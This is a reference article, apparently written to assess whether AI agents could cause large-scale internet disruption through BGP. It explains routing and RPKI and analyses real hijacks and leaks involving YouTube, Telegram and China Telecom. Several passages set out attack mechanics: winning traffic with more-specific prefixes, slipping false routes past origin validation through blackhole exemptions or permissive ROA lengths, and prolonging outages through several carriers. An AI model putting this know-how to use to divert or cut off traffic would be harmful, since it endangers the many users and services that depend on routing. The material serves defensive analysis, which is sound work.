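# Could AI systems disrupt internet routing through BGP?

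## How internet routing works and what would count as large-scale disruption

The independent networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each can reach. Internet providers, universities, banks and cloud companies run their own equipment and set their own rules. Routers at the edges of these networks send one another announcements, and each network computes its own routes from those it receives, without a central authority. A false or faulty announcement can therefore divert traffic or cut off a destination in places far from the network where the fault began.

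Operators have dealt with this weakness for decades, and much of the trouble it has caused began with a mistake. A newer question is whether an AI agent (an AI model that pursues a task using tools such as a command line, a browser or cloud accounts) could exploit the same weakness to cause large-scale disruption. The answer depends largely on who can make a routing announcement, which networks act on it, how far it spreads and how soon someone removes it.

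### Networks, addresses and sessions

BGP divides the internet into autonomous systems (ASes). Each AS is a network or group of networks with one routing policy and an identifying number. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the standard for the current version of the protocol, allows an AS to be as complicated inside as its operator likes, provided that it presents other networks with one consistent picture of the destinations reachable through it. A draft replacement of the same title (Rekhter, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol's primary function in the same terms as the 2006 standard.

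Networks announce addresses in blocks called prefixes. An address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has 32 bits. The number after the slash in a prefix is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. A /16 fixes 16 bits and leaves 16 free, so it contains 65,536 addresses; a /24 contains 256. A longer prefix covers fewer addresses and is called more specific.

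Two neighbouring networks exchange routes over a BGP session, a connection that operators on both sides must configure. When the session opens, each router sends the routes that its operator's policy allows it to share. After that it sends only changes. The protocol requires no periodic refresh, so a route stays in a neighbour's table until the sender replaces or withdraws it or the session closes. An announcement has an effect only if it arrives over a session that the receiving operator already trusts, so a stranger on the internet cannot simply send one to a router.

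The weekly count posted to RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list for European network operators on 17 October 2026 showed 79,532 ASes and 1,083,516 routes in the IPv4 table. Of those ASes, 68,356 only originated routes, while 11,176 carried routes for others. An earlier report in the same series, APNIC's *Weekly Global IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2025), listed 77,588 ASes and 1,018,473 routes on 29 November 2025, so the number of networks grew by about 2.5% and the number of routes by about 6.4% in 46 weeks. The table for IPv6, the newer addressing system, is smaller, with 236,506 routes and 36,185 ASes in May according to APNIC's *IPv6 Routing Table Report* (2026). Many networks appear in both tables, so adding the two AS counts would count those networks twice.

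These figures come from one router in Japan, and a router elsewhere would give slightly different ones. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, APNIC, 2026) reports more than a million IPv4 entries at every network observed, with counts varying by about 45,000 between networks. It concludes that no single authoritative routing table exists.

### Transit, peering and the path of one announcement

In transit, a customer network pays a provider network to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. In peering, two networks exchange traffic only for themselves and their customers. The type of connection determines which routes each network may pass on. Under the rules in *Route Leak Prevention and Detection Using Roles in UPDATE and OPEN Messages*, from the internet standards body IETF, a provider may send a customer any route it has, while a customer may send its provider only its own routes and those of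 its own customers. Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* states the rule for the network receiving a route, which should pass routes from a provider or peer only to its customers.

Suppose a company with AS number 64496 holds the block 10.20.0.0/16. (The AS numbers here are reserved for documentation, and the addresses are private ones that nobody should route on the public internet.) The company buys transit from a regional provider, AS 64497. The company's router announces the /16 to the provider over their session, with a path containing only 64496.

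The regional provider stores the route and adds its own number to the path. Since the company pays to be reachable from everywhere, the provider passes the route to all its neighbours, including AS 64498, a national carrier it peers with. The carrier receives the path 64497, 64496, adds its own number, and offers the route to its customers. One of them is a university, AS 64499, whose router now holds a path of three networks. The carrier does not offer the route to its other peers, because it learned the route from a peer and nobody pays it to carry traffic between peers. When someone at the university opens the company's website, the packets travel in the opposite direction to the announcement, through the carrier and then the regional provider to the company.

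The list of AS numbers also prevents loops, because a router that finds its own network's number in a path should discard the route. Paths on the real internet are not much longer than in the example. They averaged 4.7 networks in the October count, and APNIC reports that the average fell further during 2025 as the topology became more centralised. An announcement can therefore cross most of the internet in a few steps. *A Day in the Life of BGP* (Huston, 2025) describes BGP as a flooding protocol, meant to give every participating router a similar set of reachable destinations.

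### How a router chooses between routes

A router often holds several routes to the same prefix, one from each neighbour that offered it. The operator's settings give each route a degree of preference, and the router chooses the route with the highest. Rekhter and colleagues leave the content of that policy to each network. The router compares path lengths only if routes tie on preference, keeping those with the fewest AS numbers and then applying a series of finer tie-breakers. Popular accounts tend to leave out the preference step. Cloudflare's introduction *What is BGP hijacking?* says that BGP always favours the shortest and most direct path, which is true only among routes of equal preference.

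The order matters because carriers commonly prefer a route from a customer over a route from a peer. A carrier may learn a two-network path to a prefix from a peer and a five-network path from a customer, and still send its traffic through the customer. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) gives this preference as the reason a small customer's mistaken announcement so often succeeds with a large provider.

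Routers use policy and path length to choose only between routes to the same prefix. BGP treats a /16 and a /24 inside it as separate destinations, so a router normally keeps a route for each and forwards a packet along the route with the longest prefix that matches the packet's destination.

The university's router holds the genuine route to 10.20.0.0/16, with a path three networks long. Now AS 64511, an unrelated network, announces 10.20.30.0/24, and the announcement reaches the university by a path of six networks. A packet for 10.20.31.7 matches only the /16 and still goes to the company. A packet for 10.20.30.7 matches both routes and goes to AS 64511 because the /24 is the longer prefix, even though its path is twice as long and the university's operator might prefer the neighbour that supplied the /16. AS 64511 now receives the university's traffic for 256 of the company's 65,536 addresses,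 about 0.4% of the block. Even that small share can matter if it includes the company's login page.

AS 64511 may pass the packets on to the company after a detour, answer them itself, or discard them. Operators call it blackholing when they discard packets on purpose.

The company can respond by announcing 10.20.30.0/24 itself. Networks then choose between two routes to the same prefix, again by policy and path length, so some return to the company's route while others may stay with AS 64511's. A still longer prefix would beat both, but hardly any network carries one. Of the 1,083,516 routes in the October count, 689,958 were /24s and only 702 were longer. In practice, then, a network that already announces its addresses as /24s cannot lose them everywhere to a more specific route. But although /24s make up 64% of the routes, they contain at most 6% of the announced addresses. The rest are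 in larger blocks, whose traffic a more specific announcement could still divert.

Once AS 64511 withdraws its /24, routers fall back on the /16, which they held all along.

### Hijacks, leaks and withdrawals

A hijack is an announcement of addresses, or of a path to them, that the announcing network has no right to make. The false /24 above is an example. Cloudflare defines hijacking as malicious but also describes "inadvertent instances" of it. The broader definition, which includes accidents, is more practical because a router receives the same announcement whatever the sender intended, and outsiders often cannot establish the intent afterwards.

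In a route leak, a network passes a genuine route to a neighbour that should not have received it. Sriram and colleagues describe the route as travelling "beyond [its] intended scope". Typically, a customer with two providers learns routes from one and passes them to the other, which puts the small network in the middle of traffic between two large ones. Packets may still arrive after a detour, unless the leaking network cannot carry the load and drops them. Sriram and colleagues list six types of leak, including one in which a network strips the genuine path and presents the prefix as its own. Under the definition above, that is a hijack, even if it was accidental and the packets arrived.

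A withdrawal is the removal of a route. A router can withdraw a route explicitly or replace it with a new one for the same prefix, and if a session closes, both sides drop every route they learned over it. A router that receives a withdrawal checks the routes its other neighbours have announced. If it finds an alternative, it switches and announces the new path. If it finds none, it passes the withdrawal on, and one network after another loses its route to the destination.

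Most withdrawals do no harm. On 1 November 2025, the US Department of Agriculture's network withdrew 3,122 prefixes in what APNIC describes as a cleanup. All were more-specific routes, and the next day the network was announcing 23 prefixes that spanned 3.1 million addresses. Counting only the withdrawn routes would have made this look like a serious outage. A withdrawal is dangerous when it removes the last route to a block of addresses. Any network is entitled to withdraw its own routes, so this involves no false claim, and defences that test whether an announcement is genuine cannot detect it.

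### Why routers accept what their neighbours send

A BGP router checks an announcement for malformed fields, its own AS number in the path, and a usable next step towards the destination. The base protocol does not check whether the sender has a right to the addresses. Its designers assumed that operators who had agreed to connect would send each other accurate information. Routers also have no authoritative table against which to check a surprising route.

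Routes that look unusual are also common in normal operation. Operators announce more-specific prefixes to steer traffic from one link to another, for instance, so a network that refused everything unusual would cut itself off from legitimate destinations. *Using ML to Block BGP Hijacking* (Camp, 2019) describes Bongo, a tool that can block traffic when its path starts to run through a different country. Camp's group checked the routes from one San Francisco provider to 50 banking websites during April 2016. For 46 of them, a ban on any change of country would have caused no outage. But HSBC's site moved back and forth between an American and a British route, and a rule that allowed only American paths would have made it unreachable for eight days and then for another three.

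Protection has therefore come as additions to BGP, each of which a network must choose to deploy:

- Route filters let a network refuse routes that a neighbour should not be announcing.
- Origin validation rejects announcements that contradict a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a statement in which the address holder names the AS that may originate a prefix, signed through a certificate system called the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI); about 55% of IPv4 routes had a valid ROA in October 2026.
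- Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is a signed list of an AS's transit providers, which other networks can use to detect implausible paths.
- BGP roles make two neighbours agree on their relationship when a session opens and mark routes that should go only to customers; Internet Society's *Preventing and Detecting BGP Route Leaks With the Help of RFC 9234* says that they address errors and not hacking.
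- Monitoring services and public route collectors record announcements from hundreds of networks, so that operators can notice a false one.

### Four scales of harm

"Breaking the internet" can mean anything from a video site failing to load to payments stopping across a continent, so it helps to distinguish four scales of disruption.

In the smallest disruptions, users lose one service while the rest of the internet works. In 2015, for example, the Indian provider Hathway leaked 336 Google prefixes to the carrier Airtel, and Sriram and colleagues report that this disrupted Google services widely in Europe and Asia. Hundreds of millions of people may depend on such a service, but they can still reach everything else online, including sources that can tell them what has happened.

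At the next scale, a disruption affects one network. Everything behind an AS, or behind a block of its addresses, becomes unreachable at once, including its websites, its customers' connections, and sometimes the tools its own engineers need. Camp mentions a possible small case in which all routes to the network of Citibank's online banking site disappeared for 24 hours in April 2016. Her data came from a single provider, so they don't show whether customers elsewhere could still reach the site.

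In a regional disruption, people across a country or a large part of one lose contact with many unrelated destinations at once. A small Australian provider caused such a disruption in 2012 when it passed routes from its other neighbours to the carrier Telstra, which failed to filter them. Camp says the mistake took Australia offline for hours. Physical damage can also cause a regional disruption. In July 2025, a fire at the Ramses exchange building in Cairo, a hub of Egypt's telecommunications, killed four people, disrupted internet service and led to a temporary halt in trading on the stock exchange. The loss showed up in the routing tables, but no routing defence would have prevented it.

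Disruption at the largest scale affects most of the internet, so that users on most networks, on several continents, cannot reach most destinations. Sriram and colleagues describe no incident in their catalogue in these terms. In one of the largest, Telekom Malaysia leaked about 179,000 prefixes in 2015, and the carrier Level 3 accepted and spread them. These were a large share of the routes that existed then, but the report that Sriram and colleagues cite describes a slowdown. As in the Department of Agriculture's cleanup, the number of affected routes is a poor guide to harm because harm depends on whether packets still arrive.

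Disruption is large-scale if it affects at least a region. A hijack that empties cryptocurrency wallets or stops a search engine for an hour may be a serious crime or an expensive accident, but it is not large-scale disruption.

A local fault might, in principle, become a general one by overloading routers, which have limited memory for routes and limited capacity to process changes. According to APNIC, if changes arrived faster than routers could handle them, updates would queue up and routers would start acting on outdated information. If a router then dropped updates from the queue, BGP would not resend them, and the router might keep offering "ghost" routes to destinations that are no longer reachable, or send packets round in loops that saturate links and cause further outages. BGP would not damp such a storm of updates and might amplify it. The standard does limit how often a router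 should announce changes for any one destination, which slows a storm but does not rule it out. However, APNIC's scenario assumes that every network misbehaves at once. A single attacker would have to find a way to make many other networks unstable, and anyone who claims that such an attack endangers most of the internet should explain how it would do this.

### Access, acceptance, reach and persistence

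The sections that follow test each case against the same four requirements. The test was written for this reference, and no standards body recognizes it. It draws partly on Camp, who named two minimal conditions for a routing attack: control over the announcements of one AS, and the spread of those announcements across the internet without arousing suspicion.

Access means control of a trusted session or of an account that governs one, such as a login to a router, to the system that configures a company's routers, or to the registry where an address holder signs its ROAs. Cloudflare notes that an attacker must operate an AS or break into one, and that break-ins are rarer. With some 80,000 ASes, a few operators are certain to be dishonest or careless. Camp observed in 2019 that attacks had come from single networks, not several acting together, but software that could work on many networks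 at once might not follow that pattern.

Acceptance means that other networks use the announcement. A false route has to pass the first neighbour's filters and, where the neighbour has deployed it, origin validation. Networks then have to choose it over competing routes, either as the longest match or on policy and path length. Neighbours accept withdrawals much more readily because they have no reason to doubt a network that withdraws its own route, so anyone with access to that network's routers can get a withdrawal accepted.

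Reach is how much of the internet, and how many people, the change affects. It depends heavily on where the announcement enters. Most ASes carry no traffic for others, and a false route that gets no further than one of them harms only that AS's users. If a large carrier has the same route in its tables, it sends the route to all its customers, and they send it to theirs. Reach also depends on what the prefix contains, as the login page in the example showed.

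A disruption is persistent if it outlasts attempts to repair it. BGP does not refresh routes periodically, so a false route does not expire on its own and may stay in distant tables until somebody acts. The neighbour that accepted the route can act even if neither the attacker nor the victim does. It can filter the route or close the session, which removes every route that arrived over that session. To last, an attack would have to keep finding new sessions, or stop the people who could end it from reaching their equipment or one another.

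## National blocks that spread abroad: YouTube in 2008 and Telegram in 2026

Governments sometimes order telecom companies to cut off a foreign website, and some companies obey by changing their routing. If the change spreads to neighbouring networks, people in countries with no such order lose the website too. Pakistan Telecom caused the best-known case in 2008 when it blocked YouTube, and an Indian carrier did much the same to the messaging service Telegram in June 2026. Each company used its own routers and sessions that its neighbours already trusted, so neither had to break into anything. The damage depended on how many networks accepted the routes, how far the routes spread and how soon someone removed them.

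### YouTube, 24 February 2008

YouTube was announcing 208.65.152.0/22, a range of 1,024 addresses. The name youtube.com resolved to three of them, all within 208.65.153.0/24, a quarter of that range. When Pakistan's government decided to block the site over a video it found offensive, Pakistan Telecom apparently set a null route for the /24, an instruction to its own routers to discard every packet sent to those addresses. NANOG's *YouTube Hijacked* (2008), a presentation to North American network operators, describes this as a common enough practice among governments. At that point, only people in Pakistan had lost access to YouTube.

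Pakistan Telecom then announced the /24 to PCCW Global, a carrier that sold it transit, and PCCW passed the route on. *YouTube Hijacking*, by the European address registry RIPE NCC, reconstructs the sequence from the registry's route collectors. The announcement began at 18:47 UTC. Because the /24 was a longer prefix than YouTube's /22, any router that accepted it sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. According to the NANOG presentation, 97 networks had the false route by 18:49:30, about two and a half minutes after the announcement began, and no other provider took it up later. YouTube responded 80 minutes after the hijack began.

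At 20:07 YouTube announced the same /24, but Pakistan Telecom still received part of the traffic. YouTube's announcement may have spread poorly at first. In *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, Ulevitch (2008) told other operators that, from his vantage point, only YouTube's peers seemed to have accepted it, and none of its transit providers. He blamed restrictive customer filters. A provider whose filter allows only a customer's /22 will reject a /24 that the customer announces in an emergency. A similar filter at PCCW, listing the prefixes that Pakistan Telecom could legitimately announce, would have stopped the hijack there.

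At 20:18, YouTube also announced the two halves of the /24 as /25s, which few networks accepted. In a later snapshot by RIPE NCC, 112 of the networks that feed its collectors had the /22, 105 had the /24, and only 21 had the /25 that contained the website's three addresses.

At 20:51 Pakistan Telecom's number began to appear twice in the paths of its routes, which made each path one step longer. Operators do this to make a route less attractive. As a result, RIPE NCC's own network, which had been following the false route for two hours, switched to YouTube's within about a minute. Ten minutes later PCCW withdrew every route that Pakistan Telecom originated, ending the hijack 2 hours and 14 minutes after it began.

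RIPE NCC does not estimate how many users lost access to YouTube, because the collectors recorded routes, not traffic. According to the NANOG presentation, most of the internet was directed to Pakistan for YouTube and got no response. Even so, the incident harmed only one service.

Observers at the time blamed PCCW more than Pakistan Telecom. A commentary on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, called it a problem of "transitive trust". PCCW's neighbours trusted PCCW, which had accepted Pakistan Telecom's route without checking it. The commentary argued that a provider can and should limit the routes it accepts from a customer.

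### Blackholing, and why an escaped blackhole route cuts a service off

A null route is an entry in a router's table that tells the router to discard packets for a destination instead of forwarding them. If it stays inside one network, nobody outside can see it in BGP. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config*, points out that even a customer who receives the provider's full list of routes would still see the genuine path to the blocked service. The customer would discover the block only by tracing packets and seeing them stop at the provider's router.

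Operators use blackholing mostly against floods of junk traffic. Bhatia gives the example of a network with a 100-gigabit link that is hit by 400 gigabits of attack traffic. The link fills, which disrupts service for everyone behind it. The network asks its provider to discard the packets before they cross the link, since discarding them on arrival would leave the link full. It makes the request by announcing the attacked address over the BGP session, often as a prefix containing only that address, with a standard label (defined in RFC 7999, an internet specification) that marks the announcement as a request to discard traffic. The provider's routers then set a null route, and the link clears. The attacked address stays offline, which is what the attacker wanted, but the network's other customers get their connections back.

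If a provider honoured blackholing requests for anyone's addresses, any customer could block traffic to strangers. A network may therefore normally request blackholing only for its own addresses or those of customers who have arranged this with it. A careful provider checks each request against the prefixes that the customer may announce. The provider's own routers discard the traffic, so it does not need to pass the request on to other networks.

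Origin validation does not reliably enforce these limits, because networks usually exempt blackhole requests from it. A request typically covers a single address, and most ROAs do not permit routes that specific, so strict validation would reject many genuine requests during an attack. Bhatia refers to a May 2026 talk in Chicago by Bryton Herdes of Cloudflare on how false routes can use this exemption to get past validation.

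A leaked blackhole route does more damage than a typical route leak, because none of the diverted packets arrive. The announcement does not show that the path ends in a null route, so distant routers that choose the route forward packets along it. The packets may cross several countries before a machine discards them. The distant routers do not correct the mistake, because BGP does not check whether the destination responds.

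### Telegram, 16 June 2026

On 16 June 2026, India's government ordered a block on Telegram until 22 June. The National Testing Agency had recommended it because Telegram channels were demanding money for what they claimed were leaked papers for the national medical entrance examination. The agency had already cancelled the 3 May examination over a leak, and candidates were due to retake it on 21 June.

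Internet providers carried out the order in several ways that don't require a BGP announcement. *India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) reports measurements from more than 70 Indian networks. On Reliance Jio and two other networks, a lookup of telegram.org returned IP addresses already known from earlier censorship. On Vodafone Idea and Tatanet, the connection opened and then failed during the encryption handshake. Some providers also dropped packets by IP address, which is easier with Telegram than with most services because Telegram has its own AS numbers and prefixes. In *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, Bhatia (2026) traced his own traffic on the carrier Airtel and saw it disappear, apparently at Airtel's routers.

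At 07:17 UTC, the Indian network Reliance Communications (Rcom), AS18101, began to originate several of Telegram's address blocks, and the routes spread beyond India. One of the blocks was 91.108.4.0/22, which normally only Telegram's AS62041 announces. Madory, who directs internet analysis at the network monitoring company Kentik, followed the routes in *When Local Blocks Go Global* (2026). A small share of Telegram's worldwide traffic went to Rcom, which discarded it.

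Telegram responded as YouTube had, by announcing more-specific routes, and its traffic returned. At 16:14 UTC, almost nine hours after the first announcements, Rcom began to originate the same more-specific prefixes, and the diversion resumed. Pakistan Telecom had not done this in 2008 when YouTube announced its more-specific routes.

The false routes left India mainly through FLAG, AS15412, which Madory identifies as Rcom's only transit provider. He also says two large Indian networks, Airtel and Tata Communications, failed to block them. Bhatia counts Tata as a second upstream provider. Telegram had signed ROAs for all its routes, so any of the three networks could have rejected Rcom's announcements automatically. Most international carriers did reject them, and Rcom's version of the /22 reached only 1.6% of the networks from which Kentik collects routes.

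The disruption lasted much longer than the one in 2008. At 20:17 UTC, 13 hours after the start, Bhatia found that one of the prefixes was no longer visible through FLAG, only through Tata, inside India. Others were still spreading. He could not tell whether FLAG had begun to filter the routes or Rcom had stopped announcing them. The final withdrawal came later. The length of the disruption made no difference to most users outside India, because their providers had never accepted the routes.

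Four days later, Bhatia found that Tata Teleservices and Lightstorm, two other Indian networks, were also originating Telegram's addresses, mostly in IPv6. After testing configurations in a lab, he concluded that they had very likely reused their defenses against traffic floods, handling Telegram's addresses as if those addresses were their own and under attack. The announcements went only to customers and smaller peers, and he judged them harmless so far. But Lightstorm has customers in Nepal, where no order against Telegram applied. A Nepalese network with two providers might have chosen Lightstorm's route because it was short, and lost access to Telegram.

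### Sabotage or misconfiguration

Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, accused "Reliance" of sabotage in a post while the hijack was still under way. In the post, quoted in South First's *Telegram founder accuses Reliance of resorting to BGP hijacking* (2026), he wrote that the company was cutting off millions of users outside India, including in the United Arab Emirates, and had ignored multiple reports. He suggested a commercial motive, since Meta, the owner of Telegram's rival WhatsApp, owns part of Reliance.

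That motive depends on confusing Reliance Jio with Reliance Communications. The Indian Express' *‘Reliance sabotaging access’* lists Meta's holdings as 9.99% of Jio Platforms and 30% of an AI venture with Reliance Industries. Routing databases assign AS18101 to Reliance Communications, which Madory also distinguishes from Reliance Jio. Business Today's *Reliance Jio denies Telegram founder Pavel Durov's BGP hijacking allegations* (2026) reports Jio's statement that it runs a different network, AS55836, and had no part in the incident. Jio did block Telegram inside India, as measurements by Xynou and Filastò show, but by other means.

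Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy researcher, confirmed the hijack and rejected Durov's explanation. He thought Rcom had tried to redirect traffic inside India to comply with the order but had misconfigured its filters. He said that calling the hijack intentional would require very strong evidence, which he had not seen.

Bhatia also favours a "fat finger mistake" and suggests how it could have happened. A router normally announces a prefix only if it has a route to it. Operators therefore often set a null route for a whole block of their own addresses so that the router will announce the block, and use more specific internal routes to deliver packets to the parts in use. The null route discards only packets for the remaining addresses. If someone at Rcom copied the list of these blocks and added Telegram's prefixes, the routers would both discard Telegram's traffic and announce its addresses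 to neighbouring networks. Bhatia adds that a deliberate attacker would have kept Telegram's AS number as the apparent origin, which origin validation accepts. This argument is weaker, because it assumes that a saboteur would have known the trick and cared about being effective.

Rcom's second round of announcements is harder to explain as a mistake, because a person or an automated process noticed Telegram's more-specific routes and matched them. Madory takes this as clear evidence that Rcom intended to enforce the block. Telegram's new routes would have drawn traffic back from Rcom's null routes inside India as well as abroad, so a carrier under a blocking order had a domestic reason to override them. Madory groups the incident with earlier ones that were "intentional, but also accidental", in which the operator meant to hijack the addresses at home but did not mean the hijack to spread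 abroad.

On the public evidence, this is the most plausible account. It explains both rounds of announcements without assuming sabotage, although it does not excuse the failure to act on reports. A fuller explanation would have to come from Rcom's engineers, but *Indian backbones need AS_PATH filters* (Bhatia, 2026) describes the Indian industry as relatively closed about sharing incidents. Routers outside India received the same announcements whether or not the hijack was deliberate. Intent would have mattered more if filters had blocked the announcements, because a saboteur would have looked for a way around them, which a carrier enforcing a domestic order had no reason to do.

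### How origin validation rejects a false route

In 2008 RIPE NCC ended its study by noting that its community was discussing digital certificates for internet addresses. The result was RPKI. Some commentators had feared that routers lacked the processing power for cryptography, and the system avoids the problem by doing that work on separate servers. It operates in stages:

1. A regional registry that allocates addresses issues the holder a certificate for them.
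2. The holder uses the certificate to sign a ROA, which can also set the longest more-specific prefix that the named AS may announce.
3. The registry, or a holder that runs its own server, publishes the ROA in a repository that anyone can read.
4. Other networks run a program called a validator, which regularly downloads the contents of all repositories, checks the signatures and sends the network's routers a plain list of permitted combinations of prefix, length and AS.
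5. The router compares each announcement with the list and applies whatever rule its operator has set for the result.

The comparison has three possible results. A route is valid if at least one ROA covers its addresses and matches both its origin and its length. It is invalid if at least one ROA covers the addresses but none matches the announcement. If no ROA covers the addresses, the result is "not found". Networks that validate routes usually reject invalid ones and accept the other two kinds. Rejecting routes without a ROA would cut these networks off from about a third of the routing table.

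Rcom's announcement of 91.108.4.0/22 was invalid because Telegram's ROA listed a different origin. A router that rejects invalid routes discards such an announcement before comparing routes, so the false route cannot win by having a shorter path or a longer prefix. Pakistan Telecom's route won over YouTube's /22 because it had a longer prefix.

The length limit protects against false announcements but can also obstruct a repair. Suppose the company from the earlier example, AS 64496, has signed a ROA for 10.20.0.0/16 that permits no prefix longer than /16. A false announcement of 10.20.30.0/24 from AS 64511 is then invalid. But if the company announces the /24 itself to win back traffic from networks that do not validate, its own announcement is also invalid until it signs another ROA and validators around the world fetch it. If the company permits /24s in advance, it can respond at once,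 but it also makes it easier for an attacker to hijack traffic by putting 64496 at the end of a false path, which origin validation accepts.

A network that validates routes can also lose traffic through one that does not. If the university in the example rejects the false /24, it still sends packets to its national carrier along the genuine /16 route, and the carrier diverts them if it has accepted the /24. A carrier that rejects invalid routes does not pass them to its customers, which protects even those that don't use RPKI themselves. The decisions of a few dozen large carriers therefore matter far more than those of tens of thousands of small networks.

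### How many routes are signed, and how far invalid ones travel

The share of routes with a ROA grew quickly in the first half of 2026. In February, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were valid, 37.7% had no ROA and 2.0% were invalid, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). The valid share had risen by about six percentage points in a year. Gorman's *Routing Security Update* (2026) reports figures of roughly 62% to 66% on 1 April, depending on the addressing system, from the monitor run by the US standards agency NIST. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counted 705,032 valid IPv4 routes on 20 June, or 66.6% of the table.

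The highest figure is a record 67.43% on 29 June, or 1,065,730 of 1,580,470 routes, from a report by the network operator Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Hurricane Electric's total exceeds APNIC's IPv4 and IPv6 tables combined by more than 250,000 routes, so the two organisations are counting different sets of routes, and their percentages agree closely partly by luck.

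China accounts for much of the recent growth. Its national registry began publishing ROAs for the country's main providers in April, and Kentik reports that coverage there rose from 4% to 81%, which lifted the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%. Coverage by address space can differ from coverage by route, because one ROA may cover millions of addresses or only 256. RIPE NCC's June figures (2026) put coverage at 76% of IPv4 address space and 44% of IPv6 address space.

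APNIC's October count, cited in the previous section, does not fit this rise, since it shows valid ROAs for only about 55% of IPv4 routes. If that count is right, some 109,000 routes lost their valid status in four months for no obvious reason. Faulty input data could produce the same drop. Until other monitors show a similar fall, the June figures are the better guide to how many holders have signed.

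Signing routes has no effect unless other networks reject routes that contradict the signatures. Outsiders find rejection harder to measure than signing, because the signed records, called ROAs, are public but a network's router settings are not. Analysts have to infer whether a network rejects invalid routes by checking whether any spread through it. In the Telegram incident, most international carriers rejected the invalid routes, but FLAG, Tata and Airtel did not. Bhatia has announced a post on how Airtel is about to begin rejecting invalid routes.

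In February, 2.0% of routes in APNIC's global data were invalid, while its June table from a single router in Japan contained only 1,301 invalid routes, about 0.1%. The difference also suggests that carriers upstream of the Japanese router discard most invalid routes, although the two counts used different methods and dates.

Madory names ROAs as a likely cause of the 1.6% in the Telegram case as well. He is right to be cautious, because Rcom announced the same /22 that Telegram was already announcing. A network that accepted both might have preferred Telegram's for its shorter path, and would then have shown Kentik only that one. Pakistan Telecom's /24 had no competing announcement of the same length for its first 80 minutes. Comparing the two incidents therefore overstates what validation achieved, since the difference is partly due to prefix length.

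Repeated blocks of Twitter provide better evidence. During the coup in Myanmar in February 2021, a provider trying to block Twitter leaked a false route through an internet exchange and disrupted the service across the region. Twitter then signed ROAs for all its routes. A Russian provider made the same mistake a year after the Myanmar leak, and Madory found that it did much less damage outside Russia. When Brazil ordered a block on the service, by then called X, a provider again leaked a false route, but other networks filtered it almost completely. An Iraqi government network also leaked a block of Telegram in August 2023, and Madory (2023), in *Iraq Blocks Telegram, Leaks Blackhole BGP Routes*, credits RPKI with keeping the disruption small. These incidents are not a controlled experiment, because they involved different carriers. But of the five leaks in a little over five years, including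 the 2026 Telegram leak, only the one where the victim had no ROAs caused wide disruption, which is fairly strong evidence that ROAs limit the damage.

Services without ROAs lack that protection. On 20 June, 352,242 IPv4 routes had no ROA, and an attacker free to choose targets would have chosen among them. The only obstacle at the border for these routes is a provider's own list of what each customer may announce, an older safeguard that PCCW neglected in 2008.

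### Weak points in the validators and repositories

RPKI gives routers a new source of information, and that source can fail. A validator depends on repositories run by registries and address holders. When a repository stops responding, the validator normally keeps the old data for a while. Once that data expires, the validator drops the ROAs, and the affected routes change from valid to "not found". Routers still accept these routes, so nobody loses a connection, but they also stop rejecting false routes to the same addresses. An attacker who disabled a repository or crashed validators would therefore remove a defence without causing an outage, but would still need a BGP session to send a hijack.

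Abandoned repositories are a milder form of the problem. Some holders set up their own certificate authorities and then stopped maintaining them, while validators everywhere kept trying to reach them. To reduce the load on validators, RIPE NCC now has a policy that lets it revoke the certificates of authorities that have been out of order for a long time. Researchers have only recently begun to examine the quality of repositories systematically. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) aims to provide the first baseline for later studies of their maturity.

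An incorrect ROA does more harm than a missing one. If a holder signs a ROA with the wrong AS number or too short a maximum length, the genuine route becomes invalid, and every network that validates will reject it. North Korea has only four /24 routes in IPv4, and Kentik reports that an error made while introducing a ROA for them took the whole country offline. Such outages become more complete as more networks reject invalid routes. An intruder who takes over the account a company uses to sign its ROAs can also cause an outage deliberately, as one did to Orange España.

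### Cutting off the network at fault

When filters and validation have both failed, a neighbour of the offending network can still end the attack without the offender's consent or proof of intent. PCCW could have refused only the false /24 or closed its whole session with Pakistan Telecom. Instead, RIPE NCC found that PCCW withdrew only the routes Pakistan Telecom itself originated and continued to carry those of other Pakistani networks behind it. According to the NANOG presentation, however, PCCW turned Pakistan Telecom off.

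Disconnecting an offending network does more harm the larger the network is. Closing a small company's session cuts off a few offices, but a national carrier may have banks, hospitals and other providers behind it, some of them with no second route. Operators of neighbouring networks will hesitate to disconnect a carrier, and will probably look for someone to telephone first. That delay gives an attacker inside a large carrier more time than one inside a small network, as well as wider reach.

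Networks further away can also protect themselves. Durov advised operators to reject unauthorised announcements from AS18101, and any operator could have done so without waiting for FLAG. Rejecting only AS18101's announcements of Telegram's prefixes would have no downside for an operator, but rejecting all its announcements would also cut the operator's customers off from Rcom's.

Disconnection depends on people, who are slower than routers. The false route to YouTube reached its full extent in under three minutes and lasted more than two hours. Rcom's announcements lasted at least 13 hours. FLAG's routes began to disappear less than two hours after Durov's public accusation, so publicity may have prompted action that earlier reports had not, although the timing alone cannot prove it. Even then, the last routes that Bhatia could see were behind Tata, because each neighbour that has accepted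 a false route from the offender has to remove it separately. An attacker who controlled several large carriers, each with its own providers and peers, would force many more engineers to act at once.

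## Route leaks through large carriers, from China Telecom in 2010 to 2026

A mistake in a router's configuration can leak tens of thousands of routes at once, to destinations all over the world, whereas a blocking order concerns one service's addresses. China Telecom made such a mistake in 2010. In June 2019, a Swiss data-centre company and a small American provider did the same within three weeks of each other. The Swiss company's leak spread through China Telecom and the American provider's through Verizon. The harm varied widely among the three incidents, and the number of leaked routes does not explain the difference.

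### China Telecom, 8 April 2010

At about 04:00 UTC, AS23724, a data-centre network owned by China Telecom, began to announce other organisations' addresses as its own. It normally announced about 40 networks, according to eWEEK, which cited the monitoring service BGPmon. China Telecom's backbone, AS4134, passed the false routes to carriers abroad. The episode lasted roughly 15 minutes, according to an analysis by the chief scientist of the network security company Arbor Networks (Labovitz, 2010, *China Hijacks 15% of Internet Traffic?*).

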